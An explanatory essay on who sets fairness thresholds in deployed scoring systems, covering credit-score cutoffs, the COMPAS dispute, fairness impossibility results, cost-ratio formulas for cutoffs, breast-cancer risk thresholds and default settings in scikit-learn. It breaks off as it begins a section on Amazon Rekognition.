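# Who sets fairness thresholds in deployed AI systems: value judgements in cutoffs, labels, training data and business objectives

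## Scores, cutoffs and the two meanings of a fairness threshold

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that sort people treat individuals and groups justly. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets a loan, courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and employers to shortlist applicants. Most of these systems turn what an organisation knows about a person into a score, and the person's treatment depends on whether the score falls above or below a cutoff. Somebody chooses that cutoff, what the score should predict, which past cases the system learns from, and how far results may differ between men and women, or between black and white applicants, before the difference counts as unfair. These choices are value judgements about what matters and how much, and data alone cannot settle them.

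Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute over how to measure fairness to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The dispute resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right, and a loan application can illustrate the terms needed to explain how.

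### From application to decision

Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a mortgage. For years, her card issuer and car lender have reported her payments to three credit bureaus, private companies that keep files on most consumer loans. Scoring companies fit a model, in effect a long formula, to files like hers. Fair Isaac launched the widely used FICO score in 1989; its main rival, VantageScore, dates from 2006. An organisation that builds or sells such a system is its provider.

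To fit a model, the provider needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For conventional credit scores, the label is a payment at least 90 days late on any debt within the next eight quarters, according to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024). A mortgage lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a particular mortgage. The label is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lender wants to know, and the two can differ widely. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which uses scores from 2003, puts a borrower scoring 620 at an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan.

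The provider's engineers also choose an objective, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, which is commonly some average of prediction error. They seldom write the fitting program themselves. Instead they use a tool maker's general-purpose software package, which comes with default settings that apply unless someone changes them. Legislators and regulators mostly regulate the inputs. US credit scores, for example, may not use race, sex, religion, marital status or nationality, among other things.

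A score is the number that the model gives a person or case. US credit scores, for example, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score indicates lower risk. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, separates the prediction from the decision rule applied to it. The simplest rule applies the same cutoff to everyone, with scores above it leading to one decision and scores below it to the other. The prediction does not determine where the cutoff goes.

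In American mortgages, the cutoff has often come from the company that buys the loan rather than from the lender, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people). Many lenders sell their loans to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company whose underwriting software required a credit score of at least 620 from a single borrower until November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) replaced that requirement with a "minimum credit risk standard" based on the software's own assessment of risk. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*, Bill Pulte, the director of the federal housing regulator, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" but a big one for consumers.

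Some kind of cutoff remains, though. Our applicant could once have compared her score with 620, but the release notes point to a list of the factors that now count and give no figure for the new standard. Part of the assessment has since become public, as Sinnock (2026), in *BofA*, reported in September that Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac had released internal credit metrics. The two companies also influence which provider's score counts. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, described unified pricing for loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 and with the classic FICO score, while a newer FICO model was still pending. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), lenders remain responsible for making sure their loans comply with the law.

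### Errors, rates and groups

A case counts as positive here when the system flags it as a risk, which in lending means a likely default. (Some of the lending literature, including *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, instead calls the borrower who repays the positive case.) A false positive is an applicant the lender turns away who would have repaid. A false negative is an applicant the system doesn't flag, who gets the loan and defaults. Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other, and where to set it depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse one error is than the other.

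Readers of the literature most often go wrong over the denominators of rates. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would have repaid. The false negative rate is the share missed among those who default, and the true positive rate is the share caught among the same group. Precision is the share of flagged people who default. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, which is actually one minus precision and can be a very different number.

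The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, whether or not the system flags them. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, in this case the loan. A score is calibrated within groups if its predicted risks match the actual default rates in each group, so that in every group, a fifth of the people scored at 20% risk default.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compare groups, but most of the debate concerns three. Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require that the same share of each group gets a loan. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks this suits hiring or admissions but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require that people who would repay are equally likely to be refused in every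 group, and that people who would default are equally likely to be approved. Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires that people flagged as likely to default are equally likely to do so in every group. It resembles calibration, but Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail it at a particular cutoff, because scores beyond the cutoff may be distributed differently in each group.

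### A line for people and a line for gaps

"Fairness threshold" can refer to the cutoff applied to each person's score, or to the disparity tolerance, the largest difference between groups that a rule, tool or organisation accepts as fair enough. A lender might set a cutoff of 620 and approve everyone above it. It might separately set a tolerance of five percentage points and investigate if the false positive rates for any two groups differ by more than that.

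People easily confuse the cutoff on a score with the limit on how large a disparity is acceptable. ProPublica treated COMPAS scores above 4, on a ten-point scale, as high risk, and some critics said the cutoff should have been 7. Chouldechova found a considerable racial gap in error rates at both cutoffs, so choosing between them could not settle whether a gap of that size was acceptable.

Baumann distinguishes a fairness criterion, which a system either meets or does not, from a fairness metric, which measures the size of the gap between groups. Real systems almost never meet a criterion exactly, so somebody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a difference in false positive rates of 2%, 5% or even 10% may be satisfactory, depending on the use. The best-known tolerance, the four-fifths rule in US employment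 guidelines, compares selection rates. Often the credit department or a loan buyer sets the cutoff, while compliance staff, an auditor or the maker of a testing tool sets the tolerance, and the two groups may never discuss these choices with each other.

### Why no setting satisfies every measure

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 applicants each, half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. In both groups, the system flags 70% of the applicants who would default, and 70% of the applicants it flags would default.

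| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged (true positive rate) | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Repayers flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| Selection rate (gets the loan) | 50% | 80% |

By precision the system treats the groups identically. Yet an applicant who would have repaid runs four times the risk of a wrongful refusal if she belongs to group A. Chouldechova gives the general relation, where p is the base rate, PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

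FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from arithmetic. If a share p of a group defaults, correctly flagged defaulters make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each of them, the system wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people, where PPV is precision. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, and it is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B.

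Equalising one row of the table worsens another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 30% while still catching 70% of its defaulters, the lender would have to refuse another 180 people who would have repaid, and precision for that group would fall to 37%. To equalise selection rates at 50%, it would have to flag 500 people in group B, of whom at most 200 would default. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any cutoff with equal precision had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

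Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as computers. Neither exception helps a lender much, because groups often differ in their recorded outcomes and prediction is some way from perfect. Albanesi and Vamossy measured an average AUC of about 85% for a widely used credit score, which means it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 85%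 of the time.

Later work has made the conflict look broader. Smola and Smola show that when base rates are unequal, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the usual three conditions (the same distribution of scores in each group, equal error rates at every cutoff, and scores that mean the same thing in each group). They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the system will fail some further criterion. This second result depends on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any difference a test could detect counts against the system.

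How much the conflict matters in practice is less clear, and depends partly on the tolerance. Bell and colleagues found, analytically and on five real datasets, that if small gaps between groups are allowed, many models satisfy equal precision and equality of both error rates at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that nearly meeting their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but that requirement loosens as the permitted gap grows, and ten percentage points is a large gap.

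In the example above, how closely the two groups can match depends on how accurate the model is. With group A's figures as they stand, no setting for group B comes within ten points on all three measures. A better model could still catch 70% of defaulters in each group but wrongly flag only 12% of repayers in group A and 4% in group B. Its precision would then be 85% for group A and 81% for group B, and every gap would be under ten points. Whether the gap between 12% and 4% counts as small is still open to judgement, because it is eight points but also means that repayers in group A are wrongly flagged at three times the rate of those in group B.

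*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for a score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of people with the outcome and its share of people without it. In the example, group A makes up 71% of defaulters and 38% of repayers, so the total is about a third of the mean squared error. A more accurate model reduces the total, while adjustments that don't change accuracy only redistribute the unfairness. Because the terms can be positive or negative, unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a model is fair.

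Other ways of avoiding the impossibility result change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that behaviour stays fixed. If people respond to the rule, equal error rates and equal precision can both hold. The paper also describes a proposal by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar to require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met under certain conditions because one applies to the score and the other to the decision.

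Some philosophers doubt that the clash shows much about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu regard it as an incompatibility between statistics that people mistake for an impossibility of fairness. Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires, which would remove the dilemma. Babic and Johnson King look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. This seems a fair objection to the word "impossibility", but the lender still has no neutral setting, since siding with Hedden means making a judgement that Babic and Johnson King would dispute.

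The choice of fairness rule also affects profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* uses the 2003 scores to calculate a lender's most profitable cutoffs under different rules. A single cutoff for all races keeps 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay keeps 92.8%, requiring equal error rates of both kinds keeps 80.2%, and requiring equal selection rates keeps 69.8%. The last three rules set a separate cutoff for each race, so they are hardly options for an American bank, but they show how much profit a lender would lose under each idea of fairness.

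People's preferences among fairness measures also depend on context. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people rated hypothetical cancer-detection systems. Participants preferred equal accuracy for two racial groups when they had no sign that the groups differed. When they saw that models trained on each group separately performed differently, they often judged it fairer to keep the difference, though less so if they attributed it to skewed data collection. Their judgements thus depended on why the groups differed, which a table of error rates does not show. The participants came largely from an engineering department and data-science networks, so the percentages would probably differ in other samples.

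Disclosing such a choice means telling people outside the team what the choice was, who made it and why. A team may disclose its choice to a regulator or a business customer but never to the applicant. US credit scoring companies must publish the four factors that weigh most in their scores, but they need not publish how often the scores are wrong, or for whom.

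## What a cutoff says about the cost of errors

A lender that refuses every applicant with more than a 10% risk of default treats a default as nine times as bad as turning away a good customer, even if nobody at the lender has ever compared the two. The ratio follows from the cutoff by a short calculation that two American physicians published in the 1970s to help doctors decide when to treat a patient who might not be ill.

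### From costs to a cutoff

Suppose a score is a calibrated probability p. Flagging a person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving them alone is a mistake with probability p. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of not flagging is p times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal when p is at the cutoff t:

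t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Flagging a case does less expected harm than not flagging it when the probability that the case is positive is above the cutoff t. The value of t depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is r times as bad, t is 1/(1 + r).

In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) credit the first derivation of the cutoff to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in 1975 and 1980. Charles Elkan derived the same cutoff for machine learning in 2001. In the medical version, the cost of a false positive is what a healthy patient loses by having the treatment, and the cost of a false negative is what a sick patient loses by going without it. Both costs measure how much worse the wrong decision is than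 the right one, so assuming that correct decisions have zero cost is less restrictive than it looks.

A cutoff of 0.5 is best only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. A cutoff of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. The nine-to-one ratio applies to people exactly at the cutoff. People with higher scores are more likely to have the outcome, so the ratio across everyone flagged is normally lower.

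*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one, and experts often recommend the extensive one when that chance is at least 10%. But when the developers of such guidance consulted clinicians in different countries, the suggested cutoffs ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% cutoff accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. The clinicians were considering the same model and decision, but their views of the relative harms differed by a factor of more than 12.

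### Whose costs count

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mortgage lender earns 1 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 9 on a default. Refusing someone who would have repaid (a false positive) therefore costs it 1, and lending to someone who defaults (a false negative) costs it 9. It should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it lends to ten people who each have a 10% risk, it can expect to earn 1 from nine of them and lose 9 on the tenth, so it breaks even.

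The lending rule in Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, also includes a term for what the bank could earn by using the money elsewhere. If that is 0.5 per loan, the cutoff drops from 0.10 to 0.05. An applicant with a 7% risk could therefore get a loan one year and be refused the next, even though nothing about her had changed.

The costs so far are all the lender's. An applicant who would have repaid also loses something when the lender refuses her, perhaps the house she wanted to buy. If that loss is 2, a false positive costs 3 in total, and the cutoff becomes 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. Everyone with a risk between 10% and 25% now gets a loan. On a loan right at the new cutoff, the lender loses 1.5 on average and the applicant gains 1.5. The lender's loss has to fall on someone, such as its shareholders, its other borrowers or taxpayers.

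Counting more people's losses doesn't always make the rule more lenient. A borrower who defaults may lose her home and her credit record. If that harm comes to 18, the total loss from a false negative is 27, and the cutoff goes back to 3/(3 + 27), or 0.10. The formula works with any of these figures, so someone has to decide whose losses to include and how to weigh a bank's money against a family's home. A lender that includes only its own losses has made both decisions.

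The formula also works in reverse, so any cutoff on a calibrated score implies a cost ratio. That ratio depends on which outcome the score predicts. In the 2003 figures quoted earlier, a score of 620 meant a 2% risk of default on a new loan and an 18% risk of default on any account. Refusing everyone below 620 therefore implies that a default is about 49 times as bad as a wrongful refusal if the lender cares about the new loan, and between four and five times as bad if it cares about any account.

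### How one cutoff produces different error rates

A lender might use the same cutoff for everyone, hoping to avoid questions about groups. Suppose it refuses applicants with risk scores above 0.10, and the scores are calibrated in three groups of 1,000 people each. The members of group C have short credit histories, so the model can't distinguish between them and gives them all the group's average risk.

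| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored at 5% | 500 | 900 | 0 |
| Scored at 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Scored at 20% | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Would default | 125 | 65 | 125 |
| Repayers refused | 400 of 875 (46%) | 80 of 935 (9%) | 875 of 875 (100%) |
| Defaulters approved | 25 of 125 (20%) | 45 of 65 (69%) | 0 of 125 (0%) |

A 20% score means the same thing in groups A and B, and the lender applies the same rule to both. But good payers in group A are about five times as likely to be refused as those in group B, because more of group A lies above the cutoff. Unequal base rates are only part of the explanation. Groups A and C have the same number of defaulters, yet the lender refuses every good payer in group C because it knows less about them.

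If the lender raises the cutoff to 0.15, nothing changes for groups A and B, but the lender now approves everyone in group C instead of refusing them all. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that a rule that is fair at one cutoff may be unfair at another, and this is an extreme case. Someone who moves the cutoff for purely commercial reasons also changes the disparity between groups, possibly without knowing it.

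A separate cutoff for each group could bring the error rates closer together. But under the formula, different cutoffs imply different cost ratios, as if wrongly refusing a member of one group were worse than wrongly refusing a member of another. Some people would defend that, for instance because one group has fewer other ways to borrow. If a lender must achieve equal precision among approved applicants in each group, the most profitable way to do so is sometimes to approve a group's riskier members and refuse its safer ones.

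### Cutoffs set by capacity

Many organisations set cutoffs based on their resources rather than the consequences of errors. Suppose a council has enough social workers to visit 100 of the 1,000 families in its records, and sends them to the 100 with the highest risk scores. The cutoff is then whatever the hundredth-highest score happens to be.

If the hundredth family's risk is 30%, the council is accepting a little over two needless visits for each useful one at the margin. If hardship spreads and that family's risk rises to 50%, the ratio falls to one. In a district where the hundredth family's risk is 5%, the ratio is 19. The council may weigh needless visits against missed children the same way in all three cases.

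This is defensible when visits are scarce, because a needless visit also takes one away from another family, and so does more harm when need is greater. It then makes sense to send the available staff to the highest-risk families, at least if a visit helps them as much as it would help anyone else. The value judgement lies mainly in the budget, and a council that calls its cutoff technical is leaving out the decision to pay for 100 visits rather than 200.

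The way an organisation sets its cutoff can determine which model it should buy. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two models over a range of possible error costs. Model B does better when the cutoff is fixed at 0.5 or follows the costs, but Model A does better when the costs determine what share of cases to flag. A buyer who compares the two models' accuracy without knowing how the cutoff will be set may therefore choose the wrong one.

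### Cutoffs set by convention: the case of 1.66%

Costs and budgets at least give a reason for a cutoff. Dominitz and Manski searched the literature that followed Pauker and Kassirer and found that people have generally not based their cutoffs on the formula. Machine learning researchers commonly use 0.5, which Dominitz and Manski regard as a convention. It is well justified if both errors are equally harmful and the model is correct, but people who use it seldom show that either condition holds.

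Statistical methods for choosing a "best" cutoff have a similar problem. One popular method maximises the Youden index, which adds the true positive rate to the share of healthy people that the model correctly classifies as healthy. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly treats the base rate as the ideal cutoff. A missed case therefore counts as 49 times as bad as a false alarm if the disease affects 2% of patients, and as equally bad if it affects half of them, however harmful the disease is.

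Medicine also tends to use one cutoff for all patients, although the same treatment can harm some much more than others. In one of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, a planner decides whom to treat in four equally large groups whose ideal cutoffs are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. They measure welfare from 0, a state as bad as death, to 1, perfect health, and calculate the most welfare the planner could lose compared with ideal decisions. A planner who knows everyone's exact risk loses nothing with a separate cutoff for each group, but could lose up to 0.28 if forced to use a single cutoff. That is more than the 0.20 a planner could lose by ignoring the risks and treating only the two groups that tolerate treatment well.

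Dominitz and Manski's main real example is breast cancer. American doctors use a National Cancer Institute calculator, often called the Gail model, to estimate a healthy woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. The American Society of Clinical Oncology has recommended considering a preventive drug when that risk is above 1.66%, and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's 2026 guideline uses 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the figure in the network's documentation. They also thought it odd that the threshold doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, given that advice on colon cancer screening becomes more restrictive for patients over 75.

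The figure seems to come from the entry rules of P-1, a large American clinical trial of the drug tamoxifen. *Development of a Bayesian Classifier for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* reports that women aged 35 to 59 needed a risk of at least 1.66% to qualify. Women aged 60 or over qualified by age alone, and women with a particular breast abnormality also qualified.

According to *a stronger push to offer drug therapy for primary prevention*, in the newsletter Pharmacist's Letter, 1.66% is about the risk of an average woman over 60. The trial's designers thus appear to have admitted younger women once their risk matched that of a typical 60-year-old. This is a sensible way to recruit participants whose risk is high enough for a trial to detect an effect, but it doesn't compare the drug's benefits with its harms.

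Tamoxifen can cause womb cancer, strokes and blood clots. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved it for women of 35 and over with a breast cancer risk of at least 1.67%. Freedman, Graubard and colleagues later used a national survey from 2000, in *Estimating Tamoxifen Eligibility and Net Benefit for Breast Cancer Chemoprevention*, to estimate how many white American women aged 35 to 79 were eligible and how many could expect more good than harm. About 18.7% were eligible, but only 4.9% could expect a net benefit. That share was 8.5% among women in their fifties and 0.1% among women in their seventies. Because the cutoff equals the risk of an average woman over 60, it makes many older women eligible even though they are the least likely to benefit.

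By the formula, a 1.67% cutoff means accepting up to 59 needless treatments for each woman treated who would have developed cancer without treatment. Since tamoxifen roughly halved cancers in the trial, that is about 120 needless treatments per cancer prevented. This ratio might be right for a woman of 45 but not for one of 70.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (2013), a panel that advises American doctors, instead pointed to a risk of 3%, based on model estimates of who was more likely to benefit. This figure is more plausibly a judgement about the harm errors cause, and it implies a ratio of about 32. The older figure remained in use. *A streamlined model for use in clinical breast cancer risk assessment* describes the Task Force using 3% while the two cancer organisations used 1.67%.

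In *Variability Among Breast Cancer Risk Classification Models*, Paige, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the Gail model on 31,115 women who came for mammograms in southern California. The model classified 35.5% of them as high risk with the 1.67% cutoff and 6.6% with the 3% cutoff. Among the 11,589 women with five years of follow-up, 382 developed invasive cancer. The lower cutoff flagged 215 of these women and wrongly flagged about 4,000 others, while the higher cutoff flagged 49 and wrongly flagged 740 others.

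Those counts also show that the model was not well calibrated in this population. Nearly 5% of the women it placed between 1.67% and 3% went on to develop cancer, so it underestimated their risk. The cost ratios of 59 and 32 therefore do not hold here, because they assume that the predicted risks are accurate.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had reached a related conclusion before Pauker and Kassirer. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work, and not only when they advise governments. The argument from inductive risk, as philosophers now call it, runs as follows:

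1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

It follows that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Rudner compared two hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison and that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We want much stronger evidence about the drug. The cutoff formula quantifies the third premise.

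Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify borderline slides of liver tissue. Classifying doubtful slides as cancerous raises the chance of a false alarm about dioxin, while classifying them as harmless raises the chance of missing a real danger. In 2020, Justin Biddle applied the argument to machine learning tools that predict reoffending, and argued that their designers repeatedly make trade-offs that reflect values. Setting the cutoff for the "high risk" category is one example, since lowering it catches more people who will reoffend but also labels more people high risk who won't.

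Richard Jeffrey had already attacked the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all anyway.

Scantamburlo and colleagues defend a similar division of labour for predictive systems. Their "prediction-modeler" supplies a calibrated probability, and the "decision-maker" weighs the consequences, chooses a fairness measure and sets the cutoff. They hold that discrimination arose only from judges' use of COMPAS scores, not from COMPAS itself. They also explain why a yes-or-no forecast is a poor substitute for a probability. The lender in the example above needs a 90% chance of repayment, but a model tuned for accuracy would approve anyone with a chance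 above 50%.

This is good advice, and a modeller who follows it can leave the cutoff to somebody else, but the deployer still has to make the value judgement. Many real products also don't work this way. COMPAS sorts its scores into low, medium and high risk, and a judge who sees only "high" can't apply her own view of how serious each kind of error is. Alerts in hospitals and banks work in much the same way. Staff hear about the cases above the cutoff and usually learn nothing about those just below it, so whoever set the cutoff has already decided which cases get attention.

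Training involves similar decisions, even when the product reports a probability. An imperfect model will make errors, and its objective, or loss function, influences where. The common squared-error loss gives errors of the same size the same penalty, whether they are overestimates or underestimates. But for a lender with a cutoff of 0.10, mistaking a 2% risk for 6% doesn't change the decision, while mistaking 8% for 12% makes the lender reject a good applicant. A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible counts false positives and false negatives equally and outputs only a yes or a no, so the deployer has no cutoff to adjust.

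Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 12%. On its own, this argument seems slightly weak, since the scientist could report a range instead. But Dominitz and Manski give it some practical support. They show that separating prediction from decision does no harm if the model is correct, because each user can then apply the cutoff that suits them. If the model is wrong, the cutoff that would be ideal for true probabilities may no longer be the best one. In one calculation with a simple straight-line model, the most that a planner could lose was 0.34 with the textbook cutoff of 0.5, and 0.29 with cutoffs chosen to suit the model's errors. A modeller who knows where the model tends to go wrong therefore has information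 that the person setting the cutoff needs.

The roles of modeller and decision-maker also overlap in business. In a shorter paper of the same name, Scantamburlo and colleagues note that credit agencies might build banks' preferences into their models, which would make it hard to tell who had decided what. Their fuller paper says that, for the decision-maker to take fairness into account, the modeller should hand over the model, evidence of how well it performs, a way to turn scores into probabilities for each group, and the spread of those probabilities within each group. A deployer that receives only a risk band has almost none of this, so it in effect adopts the provider's judgement about the cost of errors along with the prediction.

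## Default cutoffs in software and products

A deployer can also adopt someone else's judgement about errors by doing nothing. Most software that sorts people or cases comes with a cutoff already filled in, and the cutoff stays in force until somebody changes it. (Toolkits for testing fairness have such settings too, for example a tolerance of 0.8 for selection rates.)

### When a default becomes a choice

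A recommendation, unlike a default, has no effect until someone acts on it. A deployer must follow a legal requirement even if it would prefer something else. A considered choice is one that someone with the authority to decide has made after comparing alternatives. The same number can be any of these. Amazon's cutoff of 80 out of 100 for matching faces is a default, and its figure of 99 for police was a recommendation. If a legislature wrote 99 into law, police would have to use it.

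Suppose a photo-album company tests Amazon's default setting of 80 against 70 and 90 on a few thousand photos. Its staff compare how often each setting confuses two people or misses a family member, and decide that 80 works best. The company has made a considered choice, even though it kept the default. A competitor that kept 80 because nobody opened the documentation runs identical software and makes identical errors. An inspector could tell the two companies apart only by their records, such as the first company's test results for 70 and 90.

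The difference means little to a customer whose photos get mixed up, but it matters for responsibility. The first company can explain its setting and knows what evidence would justify changing it. But a review has to compare the harm of the two kinds of error, not just check that the software runs or that its overall accuracy is high.

The provider chose its default for customers in general. However carefully it did so, it didn't know how much a wrong match or a missed one would harm the people that a particular customer deals with.

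### The 0.5 cutoff in scikit-learn

scikit-learn is a free and widely used machine learning library for the programming language Python. Once a programmer has trained a yes-or-no model with it, the predict_proba function returns a probability for each case, and the predict function returns only the yes or no. To get from one to the other, predict uses a cutoff of 0.5, which the library's developers wrote into the code. In scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, the developers warn that this rule is "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Their example is a doctor looking for tumours, who would rather order some unnecessary tests than miss a cancer, and so needs a cutoff well below 0.5.

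The problem is worst when the outcome is rare. In the Californian breast cancer study described earlier, about 3% of the women developed invasive cancer within five years. Hardly any woman has a five-year risk above 50%, so a programmer who called `predict` on a good risk model would probably label every woman healthy. Those labels would be correct for about 97% of the women but would miss every cancer. Using the 1.67% cutoff found more than half of the cancers, but only 64% of the women were labelled correctly.

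Any programmer can override the default by applying a different cutoff to the probabilities. The developers have also added a tool that searches for the cutoff that maximises a measure the user chooses. In one of their examples, using a measure that an insurance company defined for its own business lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.02.

By default, this tool maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. The cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy also has the highest Youden index, so the default has the problem that Van Calster and colleagues pointed out, that the implied cost ratio depends on how common the outcome is and not on how harmful it is. The developers do tell users to choose a measure that suits their purpose, but a programmer who heeded the warning about 0.5 and kept the default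 measure would still be using a cost ratio they hadn't examined.

All of this is public, but mainly programmers will read it. A manager who commissions a model, or an applicant it rejects, would have to ask which function the programmer used. The developers could have made predict require a cutoff. Many programmers would no doubt have typed 0.5 out of habit, but the figure would appear in their code, where a colleague or an auditor could question it.

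### How researchers score models

Much published research evaluates models by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, which favours a cutoff of 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences measured the performance of yes-or-no classifiers. At ICML, a large general conference on machine learning, 55.8% of the relevant papers reported accuracy. The figure was 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and 33.6% at CHIL, a conference on health. A stronger language model confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the ranking of the conferences is more reliable than the exact percentages.

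Accuracy counts every error as one mistake, whichever kind it is. Flores and colleagues make this precise by defining a model's regret as c times the share of cases that are false positives, plus 1 − c times the share that are false negatives, where c reflects how bad a false positive is. If c is one half, regret is half the error rate, and

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret

A researcher who picks the most accurate model assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

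The health researchers reported AUC, which doesn't depend on a single cutoff, in 78.8% of their relevant papers. But AUC in effect averages over many cutoffs, and for a calibrated model the weight on each cutoff depends on how the model's scores are spread. Flores and colleagues object that the weight given to each kind of error then depends on a model trained to predict outcomes.

They prefer to average over the range of cutoffs that people defend. For breast cancer prevention, they used 1.66% to 3%, which covers the competing American guidelines. A model they had tuned for a 2% cutoff did worst across all possible cutoffs, with a log loss (a standard measure of prediction error) of 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. Within the 1.66% to 3% range it did best, at 0.0123 against 0.0153, so a team using standard log loss would have rejected the model that best suited the decision.

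### Amazon Rekognition

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an image-analysis service called Rekognition, whose face-matching functions give each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that both photos show the same person, so the formula from the previous section can't convert an 80% cutoff into a cost ratio. Someone has to test each cutoff to find out how many errors it produces.

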